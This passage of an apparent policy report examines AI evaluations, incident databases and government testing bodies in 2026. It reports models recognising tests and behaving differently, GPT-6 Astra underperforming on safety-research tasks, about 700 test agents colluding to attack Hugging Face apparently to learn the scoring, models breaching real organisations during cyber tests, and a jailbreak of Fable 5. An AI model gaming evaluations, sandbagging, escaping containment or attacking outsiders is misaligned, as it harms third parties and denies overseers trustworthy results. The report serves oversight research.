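| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Industrial control system | 3 of 10 |
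| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 (a twelfth run broke off for unrelated reasons) |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The small numbers are a reason for some caution here too. If two versions of Mythos Preview had exactly the same ability, the newer one would still lead by a gap like the one between 3 and 6 successes nearly one time in five. Chance is a much weaker explanation for the December results. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were only 75%, it would succeed in all 12 attempts about 3% of the time.

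Zero Energy, the harder simulation, also supports a stronger inference. AISI now describes The Last Ones as "a small, weakly defended company network", and its designers planted a route through it for the model to find. Zero Energy has stronger protections and no planted route. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. AISI had spent five months on Zero Energy and had expected no model released in 2026 to beat it.

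Neither simulation included a defender who reacts. Zero Energy ran software that blocks suspicious activity on individual computers, but no security team was watching the network. Such a team may respond to an odd login at two in the morning by disconnecting a machine and resetting its passwords, and the attacker then has to start again with the defenders on alert. Fifteen hours gives the team several chances to notice. The simulation therefore measures how well a model can get through a network when nobody responds, but not how often a team would have caught it first.

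Other conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The computers lacked one of the usual Windows protections and the latest security updates, and a setup error let the models reach internal services they should have had to break into. However, AISI did not test how much further a model would get with a bigger budget, better tools or a person steering it. The simulated company also had none of the old, neglected systems that make real networks easier to attack. Zero Energy is probably an easier target than a well-guarded bank and a harder one than many ordinary firms.

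The UK's National Cyber Security Centre interpreted the results similarly. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said they did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. This second judgement seems fair, though it depends on the centre's knowledge of security in real companies, which the simulation did not measure.

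The public versions of these models refuse advanced attacks, but tests with the safeguards switched off will reflect normal conditions for equally capable open-weight models, whose users can remove any safeguard. Haigh cited AISI's finding that open-weight models lag the leading ones by four to six months, and expected some to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027.

Epoch AI reports the sceptics' argument that no catastrophe followed the launch of GPT-5.5, even though it matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. This is evidence against the prediction that such scores would bring disaster within weeks. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the danger is growing, because the safeguards may have held, criminals may have been slow to change their methods, or the attacks may have been too small or too well hidden to count as a catastrophe.

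### The evaluation gap and test awareness

Missing defenders and unskilled users account for part of the evaluation gap, the mismatch between results before release and behaviour afterwards. Researchers have recently paid more attention to another cause: many models can distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each.

Researchers usually detect this evaluation awareness by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers and counting how often it mentions being in a test. This method misses cases in which the model notices signs of a test but doesn't mention them. The behaviour can develop without anyone designing it. OpenAI found that reasoning about how a task is graded or supervised increased in its o3 and newer models during training meant to improve their abilities. This is plausibly because a correct guess about the grading helps a model score well, so the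 training reinforces such guesses. Schoen and Nitishinskaya wrote in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) that awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of behavioural tests.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a study at OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared the results of a safety test with similar situations in anonymised records of real programming work. In the test, an agent meets a warning or restriction in the middle of a long task. All six models they studied respected the warnings less often in the test than in real use, which is the reverse of the usual fear that models behave well in tests and badly afterwards.

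Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0–83.7% of the test cases and, mistakenly, in 4.6–23.5% of the real ones.

What the model thought the test was measuring mattered more. It succeeded 61.3% of the time when its reasoning correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when it took the aim to be the opposite, ignoring planted malicious instructions, presumably because it treated a genuine warning as a trick. These figures alone could reflect some other difference between the cases, so Hsu and Arnesen also changed what they told the models. Saying only that this was a test made no significant difference, but naming the right or the wrong aim shifted the results substantially in opposite directions.

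Developers cannot measure the gap between tests and real use once and correct every test score for it, because the gap varies too much between models. For example, a hypothetical model that respects warnings in 55% of test cases and has a gap of 10 points would respect them 65% of the time in real use. Another that scores 45% and has a gap of 37 points would respect them 82% of the time, even though it looks less safe in the test. A developer would therefore have to measure the gap separately for each model, which requires records of real use. Those records come too late for the decision to release that model, unless the company's own staff have already used it heavily.

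The study is limited because it matched test cases to real ones only approximately, covered only six models, and drew its records from one company's programming tool. The direction of the gap could well differ for other kinds of behaviour. Still, the gap appeared in all six models, which is a good reason to distrust any score for good behaviour that nobody has compared with real use.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, describes how the company now combines fixed sets of test tasks, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers search hard for failures. Fixed tests allow comparisons between models, but they are the method most easily distorted when a model guesses how it will be graded. Monitoring captures real behaviour, but only after it has happened. Audits can find rare failures but don't show how often those failures would occur without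 a deliberate search. According to Infobae, OpenAI also warned that each generation of models detects tests more easily, so a test realistic enough for one generation may look artificial to the next.

Tests of ability can be distorted in a similar way. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the same blogger, thezvi, quotes an OpenAI experiment with matched programming tasks. GPT-6 Astra met about 16% of the hidden marking criteria when the instructions described the work as capabilities research, and about 10% when they described it as safety research. A tester who saw only the lower figure would have underestimated the model by more than a third. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that this was strategic and suggested that the model was avoiding work that resembled something forbidden, without openly refusing.

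Underperformance of this kind is hard to spot because the model's written reasoning mostly didn't reveal it. More generally, AISI's researchers found in tests before release that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

Test awareness undermines some test results more than others. If a model took over a simulated network, it was able to do so, even if its reasoning mentioned that the exercise was a test. A low score for a dangerous ability is much less reliable than it was a few years ago, because testers now have to worry about test awareness as well as the limits of their own tools and budgets. Scores for conduct could be too high or too low. For governments, results that call for precautions are therefore now generally more reliable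 than results that would justify relaxing them.

### Developers, contractors and governments as testers

Who runs a test affects what it can measure and how much of the result the public sees.

| | Developers | Outside contractors | Government institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Complete, including training and records of real use | Whatever the developer agrees to, sometimes on its premises | Whatever the developer agrees to, sometimes with safeguards disabled |
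| Time | From the first internal version onwards | A fixed period, such as six weeks | Testing often starts late, though preparation can take months |
| Publication | As much as the company chooses | Agreed in advance with the developer | The institute's own report |

Developers have by far the best access to records of how their systems are used. Hsu and Arnesen could compare tests with real use because they worked with the records of their own company, OpenAI, and no outsider could have done the study without its help. To its credit, OpenAI published a result that made its tests look unreliable. But it was free not to, and the public has no way of knowing which unflattering results a developer has withheld.

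Inc. Russia reports that AISI's leaders wrote to the British prime minister on 30 November 2026 to warn that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. Governments and independent researchers may therefore learn of new abilities only after a considerable delay.

Contractors working inside a company could reduce this delay. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four organisations that will examine its models and safeguards: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It sets out rules on secure work at OpenAI's offices, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to judge how well the company's own tests capture behaviour such as deception, and to report findings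 to both OpenAI and the public. Checking the tests is a sensible use of outsiders' time because a flaw in them would affect every later result. But OpenAI still chose its assessors and had to agree to their terms.

The biology trial had a different arrangement. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by frontier developers, which had a representative on the board that authorised publication. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers registered their plans before they saw any results, which makes it difficult to change the research question to fit them. This arrangement slowed publication. The last session took place on 22 August 2025, and the paper appeared almost six months later, on 18 February 2026.

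Government institutes have no product to sell and can publish their own mistakes, as AISI did with the faulty setup of its Zero Energy simulation. AISI also ran the simulation without an internet connection, a wise precaution given that some of Anthropic's cyber tests had reached real systems. But AISI depends on developers to provide the models and switch off their safeguards. By December it had reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so nobody could yet compare the leading developers on this test. AISI said it expected to test other companies' models. It is now revising the simulation to correct the starting position and test attacks from outside the network as well as from within.

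## Incident records from systems in use

A laboratory test can't reproduce the experience of a teenager who talks to a chatbot every night for a year. If the chatbot harms her, the harm becomes evidence only when someone notices it, records it and shares the record. Several organisations now collect such cases. Their records are good evidence that particular harms occur, but not of how often they occur.

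### Who collects the cases

The AI Incident Database is a public archive that had numbered 1,618 incidents by the end of July 2026. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other document, and editors decide whether it describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out five questions for that decision: whether there was a specific event, whether there was an identifiable AI system, whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system, whether anyone suffered harm or came credibly close to it, and whether at least one source supports the essentials. The editors record allegations without investigating them, which is why many incident titles contain the word "reportedly".

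The OECD's monitor has about ten times as many records because software collects them. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a commercial service groups over 150,000 news articles a day into events, of which about 1,000 concern AI. Language models then identify incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could. In September 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards together. Of the 16 records at the top of the list in mid-September, eight were hazards, including a bank chief's warning about job cuts and an argument over whether AI would crash the price of Bitcoin. Treating the total as a count of harms therefore greatly overstates the number recorded.

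The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs a tracker that covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* All of them come from the AI Incident Database, so the tracker is not an independent count. A language model labels the type, cause and severity of each harm. People also find severity hard to judge. In a pilot described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers rated the same ten incidents, and their agreement on severity scored 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

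Developers' threat reports cover misuse that the press could rarely discover. In September 2026, according to the OECD monitor's summaries, Anthropic reported that Iranian, Russian and Houthi users had turned to Claude for military work or espionage, and that it had blocked attempts to develop biological weapons. But the company decides what to look for and what to publish. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that the numbers in such reports depend on how much a company invests in detection, and that they include harms the company prevented.

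Governments hold their own records, such as vehicle crash filings. New laws in the European Union and California also require some developers to report serious incidents to the authorities. However, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found that neither law requires those reports to be published. Officials may therefore know about incidents that never reach the public databases.

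### What counts as an incident

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions used by databases and laws. They differ mainly in how they treat events that could have caused harm but didn't. Applying the definitions to three events gives very different results.

| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | EU "serious incident" | California "critical safety incident" |
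|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank clerk stops a customer from paying a scammer who used a cloned voice | Incident, as a near harm | Hazard | No | No |
| A bank's chief executive warns that AI may destroy jobs | No | Hazard | No | No |
| Outside any test, a frontier model deceives its developer to undermine monitoring, which materially raises catastrophic risk, but nobody is hurt | Probably an "issue", which the database keeps separate | Hazard | No | Yes |

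The AI Incident Database also normally leaves out model errors that occur only in testing, and events that a system's built-in safeguard stopped. These rules are sensible for an archive of harm, but they mean the database can't be used to measure how well safeguards work, because a successful safeguard usually leaves no record there.

### Why a count is not a rate

Suppose Norfell, the imaginary developer, has a chatbot with 10 million users, and journalists report 100 incidents involving it in a year. The next year it has 40 million users and journalists report 200 incidents. The count doubles, but the rate falls from 10 reported incidents per million users to 5.

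That calculation assumes that journalists find the same share of incidents each year. If the share changes, the same reports fit very different histories.

| Share of real incidents that journalists report | Real incidents | Real incidents per million users |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10 in both years | 1,000, then 2,000 | 100, then 50 |
| One in 10, then one in 5 | 1,000, then 1,000 | 100, then 25 |
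| One in 10, then one in 40 | 1,000, then 8,000 | 100, then 200 |

The share of incidents that get reported could plausibly rise or fall. Journalists write more about AI when the public is interested in it, but they lose interest in a type of failure once it is familiar. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* combines several sources into a rough index and finds that use has grown much faster than incidents. It also suggests that growing underreporting outweighs the effect of greater attention. If so, part of the apparent improvement may be due to underreporting.

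Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when American users sought support over them. They estimated that users sought such support in 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that chatbots responded in one of these ways in 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. The estimated share therefore fell from 60% to about 33%, even though the number of conversations with such a response rose by 1.6 million.

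Mengesha and colleagues needed data for their estimate that no incident database has, so they used OpenAI's. The company had disclosed that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had graded how well successive models respond. The researchers applied both figures to every major chatbot. The estimated fall in risk per conversation comes entirely from OpenAI's grades of its own models. OpenAI also graded conversations chosen because they were challenging, so applying those grades to ordinary conversations probably exaggerates the number that went badly. After allowing for uncertainty, the researchers gave a probability of only 59% to their conclusion that use had grown while the risk per conversation had fallen.

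Raw counts from the incident databases would have made the problem look much worse. A search of the OECD monitor for the same problem found eight matching records in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained in 2024 and three in 2025. Some duplication occurs because the monitor gathers articles about an event for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that it is likely to misclassify later articles, such as those about a lawsuit filed months after a death, as separate events.

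Counts also depend on where people look. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, 37% more than the 108 in his roundup for November to January. But at least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, where Atherton noticed reports of fake election videos and then searched the local press for earlier ones. Without those 15, the increase would be 23%. The new records also include a wrongful arrest from June 2021. Atherton warns against using clusters like the Kosovo one to measure how often harm occurs.

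His search partly corrected a known bias in incident databases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that databases miss incidents the media don't report and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) adds that news stories favour novel and emotive incidents, so non-fatal technical failures tend to go unrecorded. Slow harms are even harder to find. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that a child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a distinct event to report.

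Even a complete list of incidents would leave open the question of what to count, because single records can differ greatly in scale. The AI Incident Database has one record for Discord's automated moderation, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, and one for a college ceremony in Arizona where a name-reading system reportedly skipped some graduates. Counts are also hard to compare over time, because the OECD changed its classification method in November 2024 and is still relabelling older records. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) similarly warns that the AI Incident Database keeps updating its figures for past years.

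Changes in the mix of incidents may be more informative than the totals, because a general rise in attention increases reports in every category to some degree. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of incidents each year from 2021 to 2025, and systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of all reports. AI-assisted fraud has probably become a common problem. The records don't show how much money people lost to it, or how much they would have lost to older methods.

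### The main cases of 2026

Some of the most important incidents of 2026 happened while developers were testing their own models. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out during a cybersecurity evaluation.

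On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood, published reports on the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. In METR's view, they apparently did so mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. This fits the earlier finding that training can teach models to reason about grading, although models' written reasoning is an unreliable guide to their motives.

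Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that the evaluations dated back to April, and that one of the models published malicious software that ran on 15 systems. The disclosure therefore came at least three months after the earliest evaluation. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

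The longest precisely dated delay involved a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal was accessed on 18 June and the access was discovered in August. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 12 weeks after the access and 10 to 40 days after the discovery, whereas the deadlines in the new AI laws are measured in days.

These cases show very little about how often such incidents happen. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many comparable evaluations developers ran and how carefully they checked the results. The known cases are a minimum, and Anthropic's fourth incident is a reason to expect more. Developers can't rely on automated monitoring to find them all. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

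Incident records are more informative about severity. Models under test caused real intrusions at organisations not involved in the tests, and in the Hugging Face case hundreds of agents took part without being asked to. The disclosed damage at Hugging Face and in Anthropic's tests was to computer systems and fell far short of a catastrophe. This damage does not establish an upper limit, because it depended partly on which systems the agents happened to reach.

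The Hugging Face attack is the best documented of these cases, because the victim disclosed it within three days of its end and outsiders examined what had happened. But the detailed accounts took more than six weeks to appear, and the outside groups presumably relied on records that OpenAI held. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting failures that embarrassed it, although a company's own account is weaker evidence than an outside investigation.

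The public databases were slow to record these events and sometimes confused them. One OECD record, dated 4 September, combines the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI agents' misuse of a public wiki and an unrelated copyright lawsuit. The software's explanation for classifying this as an incident covers the agents' posts on outside websites but omits Hugging Face. The AI Incident Database's summary for May to July left several notable agent cases from late July for the next edition. Until then, a government relying on these summaries would have had an incomplete picture of the summer's most important cases.

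Both international assessments appeared before the July attack, so neither could consider it. The intrusion that a developer reported in November 2025 had a human attacker behind it, but at Hugging Face the agents attacked an outside company without being told to.

The 2026 cases should change threat models more than estimates of probability. Many precautions, including Norfell's promise, take effect when a company releases a model. These cases show that a model can harm outsiders before release, during the tests that are supposed to establish whether it is safe. A risk assessment therefore has to cover the testing, including who watches the agents and who warns the owners of any system they reach.

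### What aviation and medicine do differently

The AI Incident Database uses aviation as its example of what safety work can achieve. Passenger deaths relative to distance travelled have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Better equipment and training helped produce that improvement, so it can't all be attributed to incident reporting. But aviation authorities can measure the improvement because they have clear definitions and know how far passengers fly.

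AI has no agreed measure of use equivalent to the passenger mile in transport. Possible measures include users, conversations and hours of work by agents, each suited to a different harm. Mengesha and colleagues found that, for most types of harm, the figures on use don't exist or aren't public. Developers could publish many of these figures without revealing anything about individual users, as OpenAI did with its figure on suicidal planning.

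Aviation and other mature high-risk industries also study near misses, which are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for near misses in AI. For a frontier developer, a near miss might be an agent's failed attempt to leave a test environment. If the developer doesn't report the event, a competitor may later run the same kind of test with the same weakness.

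Investigators also need technical detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that public databases mostly contain high-level information, which is enough to sort incidents into types but seldom enough to establish causes. Outsiders who want an AI agent's logs usually have to ask the company that built or ran it, whereas air accident investigators can examine the flight recorder.

Medicine is perhaps a more realistic model, because its reporting is incomplete too. Doctors report only some of the side effects they suspect, and drug regulators treat a cluster of reports as a reason to investigate, without assuming that it shows how often the side effect occurs. They can then compare patients who took the drug with patients who didn't. AI incident reports could also prompt investigations, but regulators would need records of use that they mostly can't access.

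A better system would still depend on people's willingness to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) considers whether reports should go to a regulator or to an agency without regulatory powers, and how to combine mandatory reporting thresholds with voluntary channels. A regulator can demand answers, but engineers may be more candid with an agency that can't punish their employer. It would make sense to require reports of serious harm and offer a confidential channel for near misses, provided somebody analyses both and publishes the lessons.

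## What national governments can test and assess themselves

Test results, developers' safety documents and incident reports, such as one about an AI agent that left its test environment, are of little use to a ministry where nobody can interpret the technical records. Britain and the United States have public bodies with the expertise to examine the most advanced models. In 2026 the US government also intervened in the release of two developers' models. Most governments have to rely on general frameworks, national risk registers and other countries' findings.

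### The British and American institutes

AISI, the British institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). AISI says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to computing power. Several of its leaders used to run teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. According to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26, the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

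The US counterpart is a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce. By October 2026 it had dropped its old name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, after the White House told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's mandate, which is to negotiate voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* announced that the three companies had agreed to tests before release. The centre had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the current administration's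 priorities.

Published figures for the American budget differ. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) gives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, gives $15 million, which would be just under a fifth.

| | UK institute (AISI) | US centre (CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, by its own account | $10 million a year (Associated Press) or $15 million (Institute for Progress) |
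| Basis for access to models | Developers' cooperation | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Testing before release | Yes | Yes, including models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Publication | Its own reports on models and methods | Stopped publishing its research in 2026 (Associated Press) |

This comparison understates what the US government as a whole can do. Since June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) has had a leading role in classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities, and its spending on these tests is not public.

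An institute's budget affects what it can find. In July 2026 the UK's AISI warned that lower-budget tests can understate a model's cyber abilities (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). If two institutes test the same model, the one with less money may therefore report that the model is safer.

Computing is not always the main expense, though. A dozen typical runs of Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network simulation, would cost about $2,000, but the institute spent five months building it. A small country could therefore afford to run a good test that someone else had built, if the developer gave it access.

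Both institutes are close to politicians. AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and DSIT promotes the British AI industry, for example through a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million. The American centre must both test American models and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of them by foreign governments. It also assesses Chinese models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and another country might reasonably want a second opinion on those models.

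The American centre has been much less stable. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely models performed. The centre later helped write guidance for developers, which doesn't show how any particular model performed.

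In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. An unnamed White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think the centre could gain influence and perhaps money. Both could be true, and regular publication would make it much easier to tell.

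Other governments have chosen different arrangements. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and, unlike AISI, has legal powers to demand information from developers and fine them. In 2024 Japan set up its institute within an existing public agency for information technology, Singapore within an existing university research centre and South Korea within an existing state electronics laboratory. In 2025 India announced an institute that would work through universities and other partners, and China launched an association of existing research bodies as its counterpart to these institutes. Such a network can call on many specialists without hiring them, but a developer may hesitate to give an unreleased model to so many organisations.

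### How the US government limited two releases

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government letter about two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 is for the general public and Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes the letter as an export control directive that suspended access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company shut both models down for all customers to make sure it complied, presumably because it could not sort its users by nationality.

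This was an order, although people sometimes group it with the government's requests to developers. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and US law can treat giving it to a foreign national inside the country as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, described the order as the first known American use of these powers for this purpose. Anthropic's account mentions "national security authorities" without naming a provision.

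Anthropic also said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. The technique essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration, which had found a few minor, already known flaws, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

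If this account is right, the demonstration shows a gap in the safeguards but is weak evidence of added danger, because an attacker who could get the same help from GPT-5.5 would gain little from Fable 5. But Anthropic had an interest in minimising the problem, and it had seen only a report that it believed was the basis for the order. The government may have had other evidence. It published none, so outsiders cannot judge whether the order was a reasonable precaution or a mistake.

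The order is also puzzling because the government had examined Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic says the US government, AISI, outside groups and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking them without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* relays a report that the authorities raised no objection when the company announced its plans. Access to expertise was apparently not the main problem, but there was no public rule on what finding would justify withdrawing a model.

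Two weeks after the order, the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations. The whole shutdown lasted 19 days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026). Anthropic complied with the order but objected that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute.

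In late June, after a request that came out of talks with two White House offices, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 and first offered the model to a small group of vetted partners, whose details it shared with the authorities. After that request, the commerce secretary warned the company not to proceed without approval from more agencies. According to a report relayed by The Decoder, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in an internal memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* quotes Altman as saying publicly that extensive testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". The restricted phase lasted about two weeks.

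No known legal duty required OpenAI to agree. Earlier that month, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) had created a voluntary scheme. It directs officials to develop a classified test of cyber abilities, and the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may help the government choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release.

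OpenAI received the request before officials had finished designing this scheme. De Mooy argues that the process relied on government pressure and on developers likely judging that resisting would hurt them more than complying. That seems fair. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight, so the process was less voluntary in practice than in the text of the order. But the government kept GPT-5.6 off the market only briefly, and a short delay is worthwhile if officials learn something important about a model's abilities.

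CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finished the framework by the beginning of August but kept it confidential. Neither the government nor the developers have to publish results or say who took part, so outsiders can't tell which developers did unless someone discloses it. OpenAI chose to disclose that it had submitted GPT-6 Astra.

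Some secrecy makes sense, because a detailed list of test tasks could help attackers or let a developer train a model to pass the tests. De Mooy responds that export controls have long combined public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, with secret methods of assessment. Officials could likewise publish a simple threshold for capability or computing power that triggers a review. A computing threshold would quickly become outdated, for the same reasons as other training thresholds, but developers would at least know in advance whether the government expected to review their model.

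### Frameworks and risk registers

Governments without an institute like AISI can still tell organisations how to manage AI risks. The best-known guide is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital that wants a chatbot to sort patients' messages would decide who is responsible for it (govern), work out who could be harmed and how (map), count how often it overlooks an urgent message (measure), and then fix, restrict or withdraw it (manage).

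NIST's framework is voluntary, and each organisation that uses it decides how much risk to accept. One hospital might tolerate one overlooked message in 10,000 while another tolerates one in 500, and both could say they follow the framework. This flexibility means a bank and a frontier developer can use the same guide, but a claim to follow it is weak evidence of how safe a system is.

NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency later issued more specific advice on AI agents that bypass their operators' controls during training or tests, the problem behind the summer's intrusions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten practices, such as watching for unexpected activity, confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work, and notifying the government. Developers can apply these much more directly than the general framework. But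 the practices are voluntary, so a company that wants to keep an incident quiet can skip the notification.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, is also guidance, though China has binding AI rules as well. It distinguishes risks within the technology, risks from its use and wider effects on society. It suggests grading risks by a system's setting, capability and number of users. A weak chatbot in a shop would therefore need less attention than a highly capable agent that helps run a power grid.

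National risk registers compare different kinds of danger so that a government can decide where to spend money on prevention and emergency planning. The UK's National Risk Register describes a reasonable worst-case scenario for each danger, then scores the scenario's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5.

For example, in the 2023 edition's pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill and 2.5% of those people die, which gives about 840,000 deaths. This is far above the 1,000 deaths needed for the highest impact score, so the scenario scores 5. The register gives it a 5–25% chance of occurring within five years, which is a likelihood score of 4. Past outbreaks provide evidence about how often pandemics occur, how far they spread and how many people they kill, although a new disease may behave differently.

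The same edition listed AI among long-term "chronic" risks, for which it gave no scores. This was probably wise, because "AI" is not an event. To score it, an analyst would first have to choose a scenario, such as an AI agent that shuts down a region's hospital computers for two days. The analyst could estimate the impact fairly easily from ordinary cyberattacks, but the likelihood would be harder to estimate because incident records don't provide a reliable rate. If experts put the chance anywhere between 1% and 20%, their range would cover two of the register's five bands, and a single score would make the estimate look much more certain than it was. The scenario would also overlap with an existing entry on cyberattacks, so a government could count the same danger twice.

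### Countries without their own testers

Most states depend on AI systems that they cannot build, inspect or audit. The United Nations panel found that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and it describes institutions for independent assessment as "embryonic". Computing power is also scarce outside the United States and China, which the panel reports have 75% and 15% of the total in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

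It is hard to say how many countries lack this expertise, because the better-known measures of national AI capacity are broader. UNESCO's readiness assessment, for example, covers a country's laws, society, economy, science and education, and infrastructure. The index led by Yi Zeng, which the UN panel used as evidence on governance instruments, scores countries on their AI development and on the setting, tools and effectiveness of their AI governance. A country with good universities, a national strategy and a data protection law could do well on these measures without employing anyone who can run a cyber evaluation.

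A more direct measure would count the people a government employs to design and run tests, the leading models they examined before release, and the results they could publish without a developer's permission. Britain's figure of more than 30 models is a start, but it doesn't show how thorough each test was. That matters because spending a week on one model may reveal more than spending a day on each of five.

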